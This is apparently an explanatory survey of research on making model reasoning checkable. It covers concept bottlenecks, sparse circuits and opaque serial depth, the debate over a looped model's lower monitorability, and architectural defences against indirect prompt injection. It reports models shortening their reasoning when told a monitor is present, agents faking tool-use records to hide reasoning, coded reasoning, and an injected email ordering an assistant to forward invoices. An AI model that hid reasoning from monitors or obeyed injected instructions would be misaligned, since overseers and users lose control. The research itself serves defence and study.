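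$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. If "sports" contributes 3 to the score of the word "goal", switching it off at this point lowers the score by exactly 3.

The concept module seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In training runs that spanned a thousandfold range of compute, it made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Both the bottleneck and the difference in compute affect that comparison, so the training runs are better evidence. In those runs, larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and sent more of the output through the concepts and less through $\rho$.

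But $\rho$ is a side path, and an exact sum doesn't show that the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its reported contribution would be correct, but its name would be incomplete. They therefore describe leakage as a failure of meaning, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The bottleneck also comes at the end of the computation, so it shows which concepts supported a word but not how the ordinary transformer underneath selected them.

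### Networks with few connections

Sparse connectivity can make a network's intermediate steps easier to check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. If they kept two weights, for example, (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.1) would become (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough. Training began with all the weights and usually reached the target sparsity halfway through. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated computations, which discourages superposition.

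To measure whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they did the following:

1. Give every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the shared stream) a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text.
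2. Train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible.
3. Take the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
4. Count the nonzero weights between those nodes.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary for that task.

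The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to read them all.

Another circuit turned out to be a shortcut. The task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was nested. Instead of counting the open brackets, the model averaged a bracket signal over all the preceding text and compared the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and the model gets it right. The same two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, and the model treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and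 confirmed it on the full model. This is strong evidence for their explanation because the inputs that caused the failure had not been used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Widening the models made them more capable and their circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely.

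Making an existing network sparse would take less computation, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned trained image transformers and found that their circuits became slightly larger when compared at equal fidelity. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made only the attention sparse and got simpler pathways. These overlapped with the original model's pathways more than by chance, but only to a limited extent, so an explanation of the sparse version may not be true of the original. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the "quote type" channel in the sparse model made the ordinary model switch its quotation mark, but a similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

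### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

Searching for the smallest circuit that performs a task can produce a mechanism that the full model does not use. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated earlier work on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. Drori then tested a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

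Another of his tests used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of such prompts right. Pruning had introduced a shortcut that a researcher reading the circuit would have wrongly attributed to the model.

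Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful but much larger circuits. He criticizes the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. His criticism doesn't affect the successful prediction about long lists, because Gao and colleagues tested it on the unpruned model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. They delete one weight, find the words in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To pass, the rule must work on new text, and restoring the weight only where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring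 it everywhere else must recover at most 25%.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes individual connections much easier to describe, even without pruning. But at least 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

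### Named steps or traceable connections

In a concept bottleneck, the developer decides in advance what each step should mean. A doctor can find the value for "fluid around the lung" and overwrite it without searching the activations. She cannot see whether the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 means something else, or whether $g$ found the fluid by recognising a chest drain. In a weight-sparse network, an engineer can list every connection into a neuron and would have a fair chance of discovering that it relies on the drain. But nobody has assigned the neuron a meaning, so the engineer has to infer it from examples, and Drori's pruned circuits show that a wrong inference can look convincing.

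The two methods also work at very different scales. Concept bottlenecks have reached 8 billion parameters with a modest penalty, though the transformer below the bottleneck is unrestricted. Sparse connectivity restricts the whole computation, but so far only in models that complete simple code and stories. A developer who needs a step that people can check in a system in use today would have to choose the bottleneck, preferably with rounded concepts and independent training, and accept lower accuracy wherever the list of concepts is incomplete.

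## Limiting the reasoning a model can do outside readable text

A language model's chain of thought is already an intermediate step that people can read without choosing concepts or removing connections. When a task takes a long series of dependent steps, an ordinary transformer has to write some of them in its chain of thought, because it cannot do them all before producing its next token.

During one forward pass, the computation that produces a token, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. A model with 60 layers therefore gets 60 rounds of computation per token, however long its input is. To build on the result of the last round, the model has to put that result into a token, which then enters at the first layer.

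Many tasks fit within this limit. A network can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Other tasks seem impossible to rearrange this way. In a Collatz sequence, an even number is followed by half its value, and an odd number by three times its value plus one. Nobody knows a general shortcut to the thousandth term. Complexity theorists also believe, but have not proved, that some kinds of planning need many sequential steps.

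Some newer designs let a model reason for longer between one readable word and the next. COCONUT (Hao et al., 2024) feeds the last layer's activations back into the first layer as a "continuous thought" instead of producing a token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token.

### Counting the steps between readable results

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how much reasoning a model can do outside readable text. Their paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two readable intermediate results. They chose this over the simpler method of counting layers because people disagree about what counts as a layer, and an attention layer takes more successive operations than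 a plain linear one.

They instead break the network into a circuit of elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest path through the circuit matters:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P\text{ in }C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes the same function $f$ as the network, and $P$ is a path through it. The size of $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which excludes giant lookup tables that list the answer to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes $f$ gives an upper bound. The algorithm uses the network itself:

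1. Mark the readable nodes. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens.
2. From each readable node, trace the computation backwards and stop at the previous readable nodes.
3. Count 1 for each elementary operation, and $\log_2 n$, rounded up, for combining $n$ numbers.
4. At each node, add its own count to the largest count among the nodes that feed it. The largest total is the bound.

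Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

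All the products in a layer are computed in parallel, so together they add 1 to the depth. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds. The depth of the whole network is at most 9.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated these bounds by hand, with $T$ as the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Formula | Bound at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
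| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the context of the largest model adds only 20 to its bound. Passing 1,000 unreadable continuous thoughts instead of tokens would multiply the bound by about 1,000, to more than 11 million. An unreadable memory that persists between queries removes the limit, because the model can repeatedly read from it, compute, and write back to it.

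Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes an upper bound on a model's depth from its code, in seconds and before training. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones, based on one design with a bound of 4,096. But the program later gave a higher bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model (21,235), than for the dense Gemma 4 31B (13,750). Because these are upper bounds, a higher number does not prove that a model is deeper.

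### Deciding what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which nodes someone marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone, or whether training pushed the node to imitate human text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the idea about training into a fixed rule. Their paper, an earlier version of which appeared on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in September 2026, counts a node as readable under these conditions:

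- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The node outputs only tokens that got their meaning from that training. Newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't qualify.
- Developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.
- Training does not send gradients back through the node. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this, but state it separately because such gradients could easily turn words into a private code.

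The rule about types of data closes a loophole. A developer could use a natural language autoencoder to convert a model's activations into text and back into activations for the next pass. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the system would work like one with continuous thoughts, even though it produced words at every step.

Ordinary post-training breaks none of these conditions. Reinforcement learning may garble a chain of thought, but the tokens still come from the pretrained vocabulary, so the count stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a developer can determine the depth of a design before training starts. It also means the measure cannot detect a chain of thought becoming less legible.

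Their circuits allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, up to a total of $10^{26}$ operations. More work fits into each step, so their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, compared with 4,490 under the DeepMind definition. Depths are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

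$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

With $L = 60$, $d = 8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $S = 131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, this gives

$$60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160.$$

| Change to this model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Double the context | 5,220 |
| Double the width | 5,400 |
| Run all the layers twice | 10,320 |
| Pass along 1,000 continuous thoughts | 5.16 million |

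Standard transformers gain depth slowly as they get larger. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running a model's layers twice doubles its depth immediately.

The count can mislead because it treats every operation on the longest path alike. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep by this measure because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive normalisation procedures that add about 100 steps each, or 12,200 in total. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot do hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this inflated count a flaw in their definition. They are less sure about Kimi-K3, whose attention layers carry information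 forward in an opaque state. They find its greater depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if it came from extra layers.

### DiffusionGemma

The choice of readable nodes made the largest difference for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that generates a block of text by starting with random tokens and revising them together over up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes along the current draft and, for each position, an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

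In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016 on DiffusionGemma's depth if nothing passed between steps counts as readable. That is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model DiffusionGemma was adapted from. If the intermediate results count as readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma's. The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps, but it normally stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about 7 to 10 times as deep as Gemma.

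To find out which figure is more appropriate, they restricted each vector to a few likely tokens. Keeping the top eight, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not reduce performance on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 user prompts. With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one, even in the first steps. The top eight included many tokens with no clear meaning, especially late in the process, when the model was already nearly certain of one token.

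This is good evidence that what passes between steps is mostly guesses about the final text. But the surviving tokens kept their exact probabilities, and small differences between them could carry further information, as they can in a concept bottleneck. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep, because pretraining did not give the vectors a human meaning, and they doubt that interpretability methods will work as well on larger models.

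Readable drafts also don't make the reasoning easy to follow. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. The model drafted 9 as its answer, then changed it to 8 after filling in the reasoning. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It often wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it, so the final text left out a digit the model had needed.

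DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 performed similarly in standard tests of whether a monitor can infer a model's reasoning from its output. Engels and colleagues note that this may partly be because the responses took many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, like an ordinary transformer. They also warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors much harder to read.

### Why developers want recurrence

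Looping reduces the memory a model needs for its weights at a given depth. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains this using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It runs its 22 transformer blocks twice, which gives it the depth of 44 blocks while storing the weights of 22. Looping doesn't save computation, because every pass still has to run. It also doesn't reduce the stored attention data for earlier tokens, because each pass needs its own copy.

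A fair comparison has to hold compute and parameter count equal. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, which ran the middle half of a model's blocks twice, made the model narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to restore the number of parameters. Its fitted curves suggest that looping reaches the same loss with 6.8–18% less training compute. Another study found that looping improved results on multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much the model could memorise.

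A saving that large is valuable to a company that trains frontier models. Running half the blocks twice also makes the model about 50% deeper, which equals roughly two years' growth in depth at the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate.

So far, efficiency seems to favour few loops. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass gave too little improvement to justify the extra computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) includes a literature summary written by a language model. The largest looped model in that summary has 20 billion parameters and uses two loops. A model with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run 64. This evidence makes a rapid move to hundreds of loops less likely, but no published test covers frontier models.

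### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Raschka thinks the report is probably right but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it.

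Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses loops, but as Raschka points out, his statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. If "depth" covers everything between one token and the next, the statement rules out thousands of continuous thoughts between tokens. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot turn the ratio into a number. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as them.

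OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, Astra's monitorability (how well a monitor can infer what the model is doing from its reasoning and output) was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The decrease from earlier models was "substantial", according to the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

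OpenAI did not attribute the decrease to looping. Pachocki had said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Raschka suggests that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so writes shorter reasoning, which gives a monitor less text to examine. That can explain only part of the decrease, because Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's across most output lengths, according to the passage quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but greater depth could be a significant part of it. If Astra does use loops, OpenAI could test whether depth contributes by measuring the model's monitorability with different numbers of loops.

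Many critics worried more about what would follow. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that several safety experts feared Astra would make the technique normal and lead other companies to extend it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for depth that was set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run the model with more loops and whether doing so would improve its performance. Making an ordinary transformer deeper raises less of this concern because nobody can add layers after training by changing a setting.

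### What models can do without writing

Depth limits how long a hidden computation can be, but knowing a model's depth is not enough to tell what it can achieve within that limit. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly by having models answer without a chain of thought. It estimates how long people need for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

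A follow-up tested Astra on the same suite and found that the method no longer gave a clear answer. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has too few long tasks to show where its performance falls off. The estimate therefore depends on how the researchers handle that gap:

| Short-answer benchmarks included | Task length at which Astra succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
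| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus ten invented ones with tasks of 2–96 hours and an assumed score of zero | 19 minutes |
| Only those on which Astra's scores vary enough to be informative | 9 minutes |

The researchers' own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The middle row depends mostly on the untested assumption of a zero score on every longer benchmark. The individual scores are more reliable evidence of a large change. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 34% with GPT-5.5 to 78% with Astra on chess puzzles, and from 1% to 55% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On sudoku it rose only from 25% to 31%.

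*Think Fast* also estimated from open models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the task length. If loops worked like extra layers, doubling the depth would multiply the task length by about six, from 3 minutes to 19. That matches the middle row, but it is weak evidence that looping explains Astra's improvement, because the estimate has several confounders, repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and Astra's training differed from GPT-5.5's.

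Performance can also improve when depth hardly changes. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%, even though the numbers were irrelevant to the problem. The extra tokens gave the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but added almost no sequential steps.

A depth bound may therefore overstate how much reasoning a model can do outside readable text by including steps that the model never uses for reasoning, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A test without written reasoning may understate it if the model does not try hard or has not been trained to answer immediately. The test also requires a finished model, whereas a developer can calculate depth from the design.

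### When a short computation is enough

A limit on depth offers little protection against plans that need few steps. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, consulted experts on circuit complexity and reported their view that a bound has to be very low to rule out much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* draws a similar lesson from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents faked some of the records of their tool use. Once a model finds a way to fake such records, it can use them to hide later reasoning from the monitor, so it doesn't have to work out the rest of its plan in a single pass.

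Limiting a model's depth doesn't make its written reasoning honest either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer, the hidden step was a single division, which any useful language model has enough depth to perform. A model could also use ordinary words as a code. Sheffield and colleagues suggest testing for this by having another model frequently paraphrase the reasoning and checking whether performance drops. If it doesn't, the model probably doesn't depend on a code hidden in the wording. Infrequent paraphrasing is a much weaker test, because the model can finish a stretch of coded reasoning and state the result in plain words before the next paraphrase. Even frequent paraphrasing could miss a model that rarely uses such a code.

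## Keeping trusted and untrusted inputs apart inside the network

If a stranger's email tells an assistant to forward a user's invoices, the assistant can comply with very little hidden reasoning, so a limit on depth would not stop it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions arrive inside something the application fetched, such as an email or a web page. The survey distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. Forwarding invoices breaks no such policy, and the user could have asked for it in the same words.

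A filter that looks only at the words cannot tell a legitimate request from an injected one. The two differ in provenance, which is where an input came from and therefore how much authority it should have. The application has this information because it collects the text itself, for example by fetching an email, but an ordinary language model has to infer it.

### Where the source of a sentence gets lost

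The application joins the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, the vector with which its computation starts, in a single table, so the word "forward" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Attention mixes the positions further. If $T$ is the set of trusted positions and $U$ the set of untrusted ones, a position $c$ that is about to produce a word or a tool call receives

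$$\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}v_j + \sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the value from position $j$ and $\alpha_{cj}$ its attention weight. Suppose the trusted sum is $(1, 0)$ and the untrusted sum is $(2, 1)$. The position receives $(3, 1)$, and it would have received the same vector if the two sums had been the other way round. Later layers can tell them apart only if the values carry some trace of their origin.

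Most applications show where text came from by putting role markers, such as a token that opens a user message, around each piece. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, object that the markers are themselves tokens, which an attacker can include or imitate. Although an application can strip reserved markers from outside text, it cannot remove every ordinary phrase that resembles a system message.

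### Noninterference, and why an assistant cannot have all of it

Noninterference is the property that changing one input cannot change a specified protected output. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea to computer security in 1982. With $s$ for the trusted input, $u$ for the untrusted input and $g$ for the protected output, it requires

$$g(s, u) = g(s, u')$$

for every $s$ and every pair $u$ and $u'$. The bypass test makes the same kind of comparison on a few chosen inputs, so it can find a violation but cannot show that there are none.

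An assistant whose outputs never depended on untrusted input could not summarize an email, because the summary has to change when the email changes. A developer can instead protect only selected outputs. When the user asks for a summary, the decision to send a message can be protected, since no email should affect it. If the user asks the assistant to reply to whoever invited her to a talk, the choice of tool can still be protected, but the address has to come from an email. An attacker could then influence where the reply goes, but not whether the assistant sends one.

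### What models learn instead of roles

Developers would have less need to change a model's design if training could teach it to respect role markers. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested such training by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to give system messages priority over user messages. They then inserted a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, which only a system message has the authority to lift. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message. Afterwards, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the source.

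Wang and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, to keep the model from succeeding by memorising attack phrases. In each, the user's text could be read either as a request or as material for the system message's task. For example, the task might be to label a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. If the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", the correct response was "Hypothetical". They then tested the model on collections of real attacks against a password checker.

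| Attack collection | Resisted before training | After ordinary training | With swapped examples added | With a position gap instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

With ordinary training, the model learned to carry out familiar kinds of task, such as grammar checks, whether they appeared in the system message or the user message. The training looked successful on the Gandalf attacks, but the model's outputs hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. They weakened this shortcut by adding swapped examples to the training data, in which the correct task to follow was always the one in the system message.

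The retrained model had another shortcut. Putting a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the password task cut its accuracy on a simple attack from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less damage after the task. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model treated whatever came nearest the beginning of the text as the instruction. They tested this by inserting blank tokens, and separately by changing only the position numbers that the model receives with the words. In both cases, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction. This is strong evidence for a position shortcut, because the second test left every word in place.

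Their remedy also uses position numbers. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's text would normally start at 9. With a gap of 512, it starts at 521, and the order within each message stays the same. The model then trains with these numbers. The table shows that the gap helped most against extraction and slightly reduced resistance to one Gandalf collection. When general sentences came first, combining the gap with swapped examples outperformed ordinary training on every attack collection, in both Llama and Gemma models. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by one or two percentage points.

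The gap makes the boundary easier to detect, but position is still a proxy for role. The experiments always put one system message before one user message. In a longer conversation, a fetched document may come between two requests from the user, and a single gap would not separate it from both.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark every token instead of the boundary between messages. The application labels each piece of text as instruction or data when it collects it. Instruction tokens keep their normal embeddings, while the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It does this by taking the numbers in pairs:

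$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1)$$

If the embedding of "forward" is $(3, 1)$ in the user's request, it is rotated 90 degrees to $(-1, 3)$ in an email. The length stays the same, and the two vectors are perpendicular, since $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 3 = 0$. An attacker controls the words of the email but not its label, so nothing they write can prevent the rotation.

The rotation adds no parameters, but a model trained without it has to learn what the rotated vectors mean. Zverev and colleagues therefore fine-tuned existing base models on 51,800 examples of instructions with accompanying data, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on the same examples, with special tokens around the data and a prompt that explained which part was which.

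The main test of ASIDE uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. It inserts an unrelated instruction into each pair, once on the instruction side and once on the data side. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction when it appears on the instruction side but not when it appears on the data side. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across six models. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 45.3% to 71.4%.

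The results on attacks were less consistent. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on two benchmarks, BIPIA and StruQ. BIPIA hides instructions in material such as emails and web pages, and this version of StruQ places them both before and after the data.

| Model | BIPIA text, ordinary | BIPIA text, ASIDE | StruQ, ordinary | StruQ, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 4.8% | 45.3% | 50.2% |
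| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% | 4.1% | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 14.5% | 50.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% | 2.8% | 45.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 0.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

ASIDE reduced successful BIPIA attacks on every model. The average success rate of StruQ attacks fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The average for the other four models stayed at about 50%. Mistral also carried out fewer legitimate instructions on the separation test (25.3%, down from 45.0%), which may account for part of its improvement against attacks. Zverev and colleagues think the drop in instructions carried out reflects a brittle measure, because Mistral did slightly better than before in a general comparison of answers.

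A further experiment shows that the rotation itself affects what the model does. ASIDE models carried out an instruction inserted in the data almost twice as often when the researchers left only that instruction's embeddings unrotated, although its wording was the same. This is good evidence that a change that takes little compute has a real effect, but the tests covered single exchanges with models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the attacks came from fixed collections. An attacker who knew about the rotation might find wording that works better against it.

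### Adding a role vector, once or repeatedly

An earlier method adds a learned vector for the role instead of rotating. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, sort text into system instructions, user instructions, third-party data and the model's own output, and compute

$$e_t = E_{\text{token}}(x_t) + E_{\text{role}}(r_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the token and $r_t$ its role. If the role vector for data is $(0.2, -0.1)$, the embedding $(3, 1)$ becomes $(3.2, 0.9)$.

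Zverev and colleagues tested this method and found no consistent gain over ordinary models. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the separation score to 34.7%. The reason may be that the distinction between instructions and data fades in later layers. With either added role vectors or ASIDE, a linear probe could separate the two perfectly at the first layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this separation stayed high throughout the ASIDE model, but with added role vectors it fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model.

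If the role signal fades as the computation proceeds, a developer can supply it again. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes a method that adds role signals to the intermediate layers as well as the input. It gives system and user instructions the highest privilege, data a lower one, and the model's own response the lowest. Later layers then don't have to recover the role from what remains of the input signal. But the added signals don't restrict what those layers compute, so the layers can still fail to use them.

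*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses single role vectors, combining them with special tokens to represent five levels of authority in Llama 3.1 8B. Software determines each token's level from the special tokens around it, so the labels are only as reliable as the step that keeps those special tokens out of untrusted text. ASIDE avoids this weakness by having the application pass the labels separately.

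### What a system prompt changes inside a model

Telling trusted text apart is of little use if it then has no effect. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, studied how system prompts change the activations of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 general questions under 20 system prompts and compared the activations at each layer with those from a run without a prompt. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is

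$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the tokens have the same relations to one another in both runs. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its score fell below 0.95.

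In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed an average of 50.3% of layers, compared with 7.3% for safety prompts. A prompt that removed all restrictions produced nearly the same layer-by-layer profile as restrictive prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that the models process restrictive and permissive prompts through nearly identical computational pathways.

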